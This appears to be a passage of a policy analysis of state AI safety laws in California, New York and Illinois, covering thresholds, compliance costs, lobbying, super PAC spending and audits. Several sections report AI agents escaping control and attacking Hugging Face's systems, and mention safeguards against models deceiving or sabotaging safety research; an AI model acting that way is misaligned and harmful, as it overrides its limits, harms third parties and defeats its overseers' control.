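| Alibaba | No | All duties if it trains above 10^26, since its revenue is far above $500 million |
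| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | No | None below 10^26; above it, light duties unless revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Startups that train smaller models | Varies | None |

The law makes no exception for foreign developers or for those that release their models' weights. But many of these developers may fall below the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek's later models may have used much more.

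These gaps make SB 53 a poor tool for raising rivals' costs. If Anthropic's large American competitors raised their prices to pay for compliance, customers could move to an exempt open model, which would limit Anthropic's gain. A Chinese company that crossed both thresholds might ignore the law, since California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

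The revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so it may cover more companies than it appears to. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with an ordinary minority stake should not count, although Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors.

### What compliance might cost

Compliance costs depend on how much a developer already does. To illustrate with assumed figures, a developer with almost no safety paperwork might need 20 employees at $400,000 each, plus $2 million of outside legal and technical help, for a total of $10 million a year. A developer with good existing practice might need to add only $2 million.

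| Developer | Yearly revenue | Added cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, good existing practice | $65 billion | $2 million | 0.003% |
| Very large, thin practice | $65 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |
| Just above the threshold, good existing practice | $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| Just above the threshold, thin practice | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |

On these assumptions, the fourth developer pays 650 times as large a share of its revenue as the first. Its smaller revenue accounts for a factor of 130, and the other factor of five arises because its existing practice covered less of what the law requires. The burden is very unequal, as critics of these laws suspect. Still, a cost of 2% of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of the market. Anthropic gains nothing from a fixed cost like this one unless a rival leaves or competes less hard.

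The cost is also modest compared with that of training. Reaching 10^26 operations with chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second takes about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, a single run costs roughly $70 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

This conclusion depends on the assumed cost. If full compliance cost $100 million a year, a developer at the threshold would spend 20% of its revenue on it, and SB 53 could discourage companies from growing into serious competitors. The duties seem to require far less work than that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and the law doesn't specify any test that a developer must run. SB 53 requires the most expensive parts of a safety program, such as securing model weights or testing for help with biological weapons,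 only to the extent that a developer's own framework promises them.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also a larger share of revenue for smaller companies, at 0.2% for a company at the revenue threshold and 0.0015% for one with $65 billion. In the illustration, a developer that was already doing little of what the law requires could save money by ignoring it, unless the attorney general proved more than ten violations a year. Bad publicity would probably deter most large companies from ignoring the law before the fines did.

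### Growing companies and contracts

Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below the thresholds to avoid the heavier duties. The illustration suggests that few would limit their revenue for this reason. If a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, growing from $500 million to $520 million would pay for $10 million of compliance. Holding back would make sense only for a company that expected to stop growing within that range, and investors usually fund frontier developers in the hope that they will grow well beyond it.

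The computing threshold is easier to avoid, since a developer knows in advance roughly how large a training run will be. But a company that stays below it to escape the duties may end up with a weaker model. If the company can build an equally capable model with less computing power, the law will not cover a model it was probably meant to cover. This would fail to protect the public, but it would not hurt competition.

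Some duties could also spread to exempt companies through contracts, as the GDPR's history suggests. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects corporate legal and purchasing departments to ask whether SB 53 applies to them and to question their AI suppliers about it. The company has a commercial interest in such questions, so its prediction is weak evidence. A startup that builds on Claude or GPT could answer many of these questions by pointing to the model developer's framework. A startup that trains its own smaller model would find them harder to answer because it would have no such document to pass on.

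### The first frameworks and the first complaint

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By June 2026 the other four developers in the first table had published or updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Anthropic's framework B-, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C- and xAI's D. They complained that the frameworks rarely include numerical thresholds for triggering stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) made the same criticism and noted that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standardized audits exist.

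SB 53 does not provide that check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation, made by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for extra safeguards on such models, for example to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

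OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

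Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the company could easily have rewritten the promise it is accused of breaking. If OpenAI is right, its framework's vague wording protected it from a penalty that precise wording might have brought. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Until a court or the attorney general settles this, SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vaguely, and it may burden most the developers whose commitments are most specific. This risk falls on Anthropic, the law's main supporter, because its framework is the most detailed of the five, according to the index.

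### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Wiener said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047.

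California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and sued the company on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, missed signs that the models had escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and failed to follow its internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

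The suit invokes California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can use it against conduct that SB 53's narrow definitions leave out. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants court orders that would change how the company works.

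According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. If the numbers are right, the state learned of more than 50 incidents through an investigation that followed a highly public attack. A broader reporting duty might have revealed them earlier. SB 53's main weakness on incidents, then, has been that it requires too little reporting. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

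Critics of AI regulation also worry that it will delay new models. Governments did hold up releases in 2026. In the clearest case, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. This hurt the company that critics accuse of wanting regulation. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model.

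## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent for and against it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of it replaced with California's wording. The dispute continued in a 2026 congressional primary, where political groups funded by AI executives, companies and investors spent more than $20 million for and against Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors.

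### From a ban on risky releases to California's wording

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a serious crime that a model committed by itself. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a fine, so a court could have decided whether a developer's precautions were good enough, as under SB 1047.

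Hochul signed this text in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Ten days before signing, she had proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53 almost word for word, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the few provisions the sponsors won back. The last column below follows the amendments introduced in the New York State Senate (2026).

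| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
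| Content of the safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | The developer's general approach | In detail, how the developer handles the risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that harm nobody | Reportable if they showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

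The final RAISE Act kept the sponsors' 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped most of the incidents the deadline was meant to cover. The June bill covered stolen model weights, failed safety controls and models acting without a user's request, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That bill would have taken effect in March 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California's law did not cover that attack.

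The change in threshold helped developers with plenty of capital but little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. It has no revenue but may be training very large models, so the June bill could have covered it. The amended law leaves it with only the light duties.

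Hochul's rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the change "let China off the hook", since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique. But even under the June bill, a company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that used distillation to save money might have stayed below the threshold.

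The June bill created no new agency, but the amended law sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider new reporting requirements. The office might therefore restore some of the lost reporting without another vote. Gounardes called the amended law the strongest in the country, while San Francisco Public Press found its effect nearly indistinguishable from that of California's law. The newspaper is closer to the truth about the duties themselves, but the office could widen the difference between the two laws.

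Large developers must pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as Anthropic if the department split the cost equally, but less than a hundredth as much if the department split it in proportion to revenue.

### Who wanted California's text

Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that a representative of the trade group Tech:NYC had told the New York Times that the group also wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California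 as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

Hochul's motives are still unclear. The bill's supporters had raised money for her too, including nearly $250,000 at an event Bores co-hosted. Lapowsky's sources said her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the group preferred some of the original wording. One source guessed she feared Leading the Future, a political network that released its first advertisement against Bores the same week. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. She may also have wanted both states to have the same rules while President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws.

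The evidence on the RAISE Act does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The text clearly moved toward what the industry wanted, and the industry lobbied for the change, but Hochul also had her own reasons for it, so the industry's influence remains uncertain. If this was capture, it was the kind that weakens rules, and the revenue threshold made the law less of a barrier to new laboratories.

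### Anthropic's reservations and later support

Anthropic took no official position when the legislature passed the bill. Jack Clark, its head of policy, wrote on X that the bill was too broad and could be a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. He worried about multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. He also thought the 72-hour deadline was too short and that developers might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted against them.

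Bores called Clark's remark about smaller companies misleading because the bill applied only to developers with more than $100 million in training costs. That answers the concern for ordinary startups, but not fully for a laboratory that has spent its investors' money on training and has nothing to sell yet, since a $10 million fine would be a serious loss for it. However, $10 million was the maximum, and the attorney general would have had to ask for a penalty that reflected the severity of the violation.

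Clark's objections don't suggest that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors. The June bill was stricter and would have reached new laboratories that SB 53's main duties leave out, yet Anthropic didn't support it, and it could have kept quiet and let the bill pass. Anthropic had also asked for a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours during the debate over SB 1047, so its position was at least consistent.

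Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support once Hochul and the legislature had agreed on the weaker text. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, hoped the two states' laws would inspire Congress to build on them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI's Chris Lehane also welcomed New York's decision to join California but still preferred a single federal standard. The new law added little work for either company because California already required nearly all of it.

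### The advertising campaigns

Some of the opposition came from supporters of open models. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched in 2023, includes technology companies and universities. On June 10, 2025, it wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York as a center of AI innovation (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control and effectively block the release of open frontier models in the state.

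The first claim was too strong. The June bill counted harm by another person against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better precautions could have prevented it. It also gave private citizens no right to sue. The second claim was more plausible, because before releasing a model's weights, a developer would have had to consider how people might modify it.

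In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the alliance ran advertisements against the bill on Meta's platforms. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's records to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. That would be about a cent per person, which shows how cheaply a group can reach a large audience but is little evidence of how much the alliance's members were willing to pay.

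The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent considerably more. Transformer found that by October 2025 it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York and had spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about RAISE alone had appeared more than six million times. Transformer's article *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that the Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that opposed SB 53, said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. This was wrong about most startups, which spend nowhere near $100 million on training.

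### Leading the Future, Public First and the Bores race

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. His campaign soon drew spending from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its page on Public First, part of a project by the writer Molly White that compiles federal election filings.

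| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit |
| Spending on federal races in the 2026 elections | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Spending on Bores | $8.2 million against him | About $13 million to $15 million for him |

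Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Leading the Future claimed that it and affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Its filings for that period recorded $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors.

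Public First is no more transparent about its nonprofit. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's parent, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for policy campaigns can free other donations for elections. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about three quarters of the $20.7 million raised by the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backed Bores (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

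Leading the Future attacked Bores mainly over the RAISE Act. In an early advertisement, it said that laws like the act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The network spent money on 50 races, but essentially all of the money it spent opposing candidates went against Bores.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while Sledge's total for the two networks implies about $13 million. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million in his favor, presumably because other groups helped too. By any of these figures, the side supporting Bores spent much more than the side opposing him.

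Leading the Future opposed Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who lost, but it may not have gained a friendlier member of Congress, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It is also unclear whether the attacks worked, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without the spending on both sides.

The industry did no better in the November elections. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

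### What the spending says about motives

OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI helped pay for the campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE. Spending figures don't show what changes a company wanted, however. The largest developers should have welcomed the act if it would have protected them from competition, so their conduct is a real problem for the theory that such laws serve incumbents in general, though less of one for the narrower claim that they serve Anthropic.

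Critics of the law can reasonably reply that Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and that if regulation raises the costs of Anthropic's smaller rivals, their investors would be expected to spend money to stop it. This argument fails for most startups, because the bill exempted them, but it has some force for new laboratories with a lot of capital. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway's firm, SV Angel, were both early investors in Safe Superintelligence, which the June bill might have covered.

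The timing counts against this reply as an explanation of the campaign against Bores. By December 19, 2025, legislators had agreed to the revenue threshold that would spare such laboratories. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of that month and still had $49.6 million, so they had spent only about $1.2 million in total. At least $7 million of the $8.2 million spent against Bores therefore came after the bill had been rewritten, so the donors were very unlikely to be trying to avoid its costs.

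A better explanation is that the donors wanted to discourage other legislators from writing strict bills and to elect a Congress that would override state laws. The $75 million that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave also fits this explanation, because it is far more than publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents would likely cost. The size of their gifts is compatible both with a sincere belief that state regulation would slow American AI and with a wish to protect their investments from stricter rules later.

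Anthropic's $20 million gift is equally ambiguous. It is 100 times the $200,000 that San Francisco Public Press found Anthropic had spent on lobbying over SB 53, but only about 0.03% of the company's annualized revenue, reported as $65 billion in August 2026. The gift makes it less likely that Anthropic supported SB 53 only to head off harsher laws, because a company with that aim would have little reason to fund a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards. A company that hoped to raise its rivals' costs might fund such a group, and so might one that was worried about the technology.

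## Illinois: a liability shield, then mandatory audits

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing AI bills in Illinois and then both endorsed a third. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety documents. Anthropic opposed that bill and backed SB 3261, which was stricter than the laws in California and New York. In May, both companies endorsed SB 315, a milder bill that developed from SB 3261 and kept its requirement for yearly outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

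| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Optional, but a condition of the shield | Mandatory | Mandatory from 2028 |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Lawsuits over a catastrophe | Mostly blocked | Allowed as before | Allowed as before |
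| Revenue at which the main duties start | No revenue test | $500 million, or $25 million for popular chatbots | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | None for failing to publish | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Support from the two companies | OpenAI, which later disowned the shield | Anthropic | Both |

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Under ordinary negligence law, people whom a product harms can win damages by proving that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have changed this for "critical harms". These were harms in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. They also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological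 or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if:

1. it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
2. it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
3. it had published a report with the model that summarized its risk assessments and its response to them.

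Carelessness alone would no longer have made a developer liable. Victims would have had to prove either recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known serious risk, or a failure in the developer's paperwork.

That paperwork would have been easy to produce. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of subjects such as tests, safeguards and cybersecurity, and nobody would have checked whether the safeguards were good enough. It had to say "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could say it would use none. The developer had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so it was unclear whether it would stay protected if it dropped its promised monitoring afterward. The developer did not have to publish anything for a new model if it reasonably expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

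A developer with a similar protocol could also comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by making an agreement that let a federal agency test its models and release information about tests of models already on the market. The EU option required only an agreement to be bound, so a developer might have kept its protection even if it later broke the code. Following another state's "substantially similar" rules also counted as compliance, so obeying California's SB 53 might have been enough to gain immunity in Illinois.

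OpenAI had asked California for something similar in August 2025, when Lehane wrote to Newsom that EU and federal commitments should satisfy the state's rules. The blogger nomadsvagabonds called that request "regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, meaning OpenAI would choose whichever rules suited it best. SB 3444 had almost the same options but offered a much larger reward, the liability shield. OpenAI had already made both kinds of commitment, so it could probably have qualified with very little new work.

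Under the $1 billion cutoff, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million in damage could have owed all of it, but if the damage had reached $2 billion, it could have owed nothing. The shield also covered only frontier developers, so a startup with a smaller model would have stayed liable for a disaster of any size.

The shield could have weakened precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the disaster should buy it. A developer with the shield would save $10 million by not buying it, unless a court would call that reckless. The shield would have removed most of the incentive that liability creates, though that incentive is imperfect because no company can pay out more than it has.

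Other dangerous industries face stricter rules. Companies are liable for oil spills and nuclear accidents even if they were not at fault (PPC Land, 2026). US nuclear companies also fund shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, warned against copying the nuclear system without nuclear-style regulation, because scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but do not yet know this for AI. This is also a good argument against SB 3444, because if legislators don't know which precautions to require, the threat of damages at least gives developers a reason to look for them.

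### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, arguing that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety" but that state laws could help if they led toward a federal system. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Bill Cunningham, had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* But in April Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would give developers sweeping protection. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability.

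In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the shield. She said the company had backed SB 3444 because it helped coordinate safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval. The bill gives this account some support, because the whole act, including the shield, would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

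Still, the explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main legal effect. A developer that published nothing would have lost only that protection. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson also told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this". On May 22, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

The theory that companies use regulatory capture to weaken rules predicts that they would back a disclosure bill with a liability shield. OpenAI backed away from the shield after strong criticism, when the provision already looked likely to fail, so its retreat is only weak evidence that it never wanted the shield. Philip Morris likewise ended up supporting a tobacco law without the protection from lawsuits it had once demanded.

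### Did Anthropic have a commercial reason to oppose the shield?

Anthropic said that a transparency law should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The shield would have protected Anthropic too. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so it was turning down a valuable benefit that it could have had with little extra effort.

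Anthropic might still have gained commercially from keeping liability in place. Expected damages grow with the use of a model, so they work more like a cost per unit than like the fixed cost of writing a framework. If Anthropic thought its models were much less likely than its competitors' to cause a disaster, it could expect liability to raise their costs by more than its own. In the two-firm example, it would gain if its rival's unit cost rose by more than twice as much as its own. Meta could be especially exposed because it has released models that other people can modify and misuse. But this advantage depends on Anthropic being safer, or at least on courts and insurers thinking so. If it is safer, liability rewards it for the same conduct that protects the public.

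Anthropic also had a simpler commercial reason to oppose SB 3444: its reputation. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic could oppose an unpopular bill and look more responsible than OpenAI without giving up much. Still, its opposition was consistent with its 2024 request that California make developers share liability when a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

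Anthropic's support for SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is better evidence of its motives. The bill would have required a large developer's plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out, and barred the developer from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. It would also have protected all employees who reported dangers, not just safety staff, and let the attorney general update which developers it covered.

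These rules went far beyond SB 53. They also resembled provisions that Anthropic had not supported elsewhere. In 2024 it objected to letting California judge a company's precautions before any harm occurred, and it took no official position on the New York bill that banned risky releases. SB 3261 was easier for Anthropic to accept in other ways. Its maximum penalty was $1 million, against $10 million for a first violation in the New York bill, and it gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had wanted in California. Anthropic may also have expected legislators to soften the bill.

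One part of SB 3261 would probably have burdened OpenAI more. The bill required child-protection plans from companies that had at least $25 million in revenue and ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. ChatGPT has a much larger consumer audience than Claude, and the rule would also have covered companies far smaller than either developer. But the maximum penalty for breaking the chatbot rules was only $50,000, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic hoped to damage a rival. (Munis wrote that the bill would make developers liable for harm to children. Its text only set penalties for breaking its own rules and created no new right to damages.)

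### What the auditors check

SB 315 dropped SB 3261's child-protection rules and its ban on risky releases. Dougherty reports that State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored SB 3261, said she switched bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in negotiations. It is not clear whose red lines they were. SB 315 also narrowed incident reporting. SB 3261 would have required developers to report a loss of control that hurt nobody if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 315 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a repeat of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face unless the model had also deceived the developer.

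That left the first state requirement for outside audits of frontier developers. MultiState notes that advocates pushed for audits in California and New York but did not get them into either law. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that later grows past the revenue threshold gets 90 days before the requirement applies.

The audit covers compliance with the section of SB 315 on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor checks whether the developer has published what the section requires and followed its own framework, and examines internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The audit report must describe any important failures, give the developer's reasons for them and recommend improvements. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether a safeguard is strong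 enough. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) therefore overstates the audits' scope when it describes them as examining models' risks and safeguards.

The Illinois General Assembly did set conditions on who can perform the audit:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience in employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.
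- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive a redacted copy, but SB 3261 would have let the attorney general inspect the full report.

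Vague frameworks will be hard to audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a developer that says it "may also solicit external expert input", a promise it can hardly break. SB 3261 would have required auditors to point out any promise too unclear to check. This could have helped in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous. SB 315 has no such requirement, though an auditor could still raise the problem when recommending improvements.

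SB 315 also treats liability very differently from SB 3444. It creates no new right for private citizens to sue, but it expressly preserves their existing rights. Victims can still sue a developer for negligence if it passes its audit and then causes a disaster, and a failed audit may give them useful evidence.

### Why the companies accepted audits

Trade groups objected to the audit requirement. NetChoice (2026) testified that there were no recognized standards or certified auditors for frontier AI safety, so developers might face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet a requirement that was impossible to meet. It also said compliance would hurt startups more than large incumbents. The CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill too.

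The lack of standards is a real problem, because the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that don't yet exist for this work. But auditors have until 2028 to develop some, and checking whether a company kept its own written promises is easier than measuring how dangerous its models are. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. NetChoice's other arguments are weaker. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out nearly all startups. NetChoice also attacked a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but that ban was in SB 3261, not in the version of SB 315 that passed.

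Anthropic said the bill would turn practices that leading developers already followed into a baseline for everyone, according to the television station WAND. That was true of publishing frameworks but much less true of audits, because no standardized audits existed. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary argued in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state would no longer have to take companies' word that they were complying. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, had expected the company to push for a bill without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised that it endorsed this one, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

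The theory that companies use regulatory capture to weaken rules doesn't explain their support for audits very well. They accepted a duty that did not exist in California or New York and got no liability shield in return. Low cost explains part of their support, since even an audit costing a few million dollars a year would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Developers can also make audits easier to pass by promising less.

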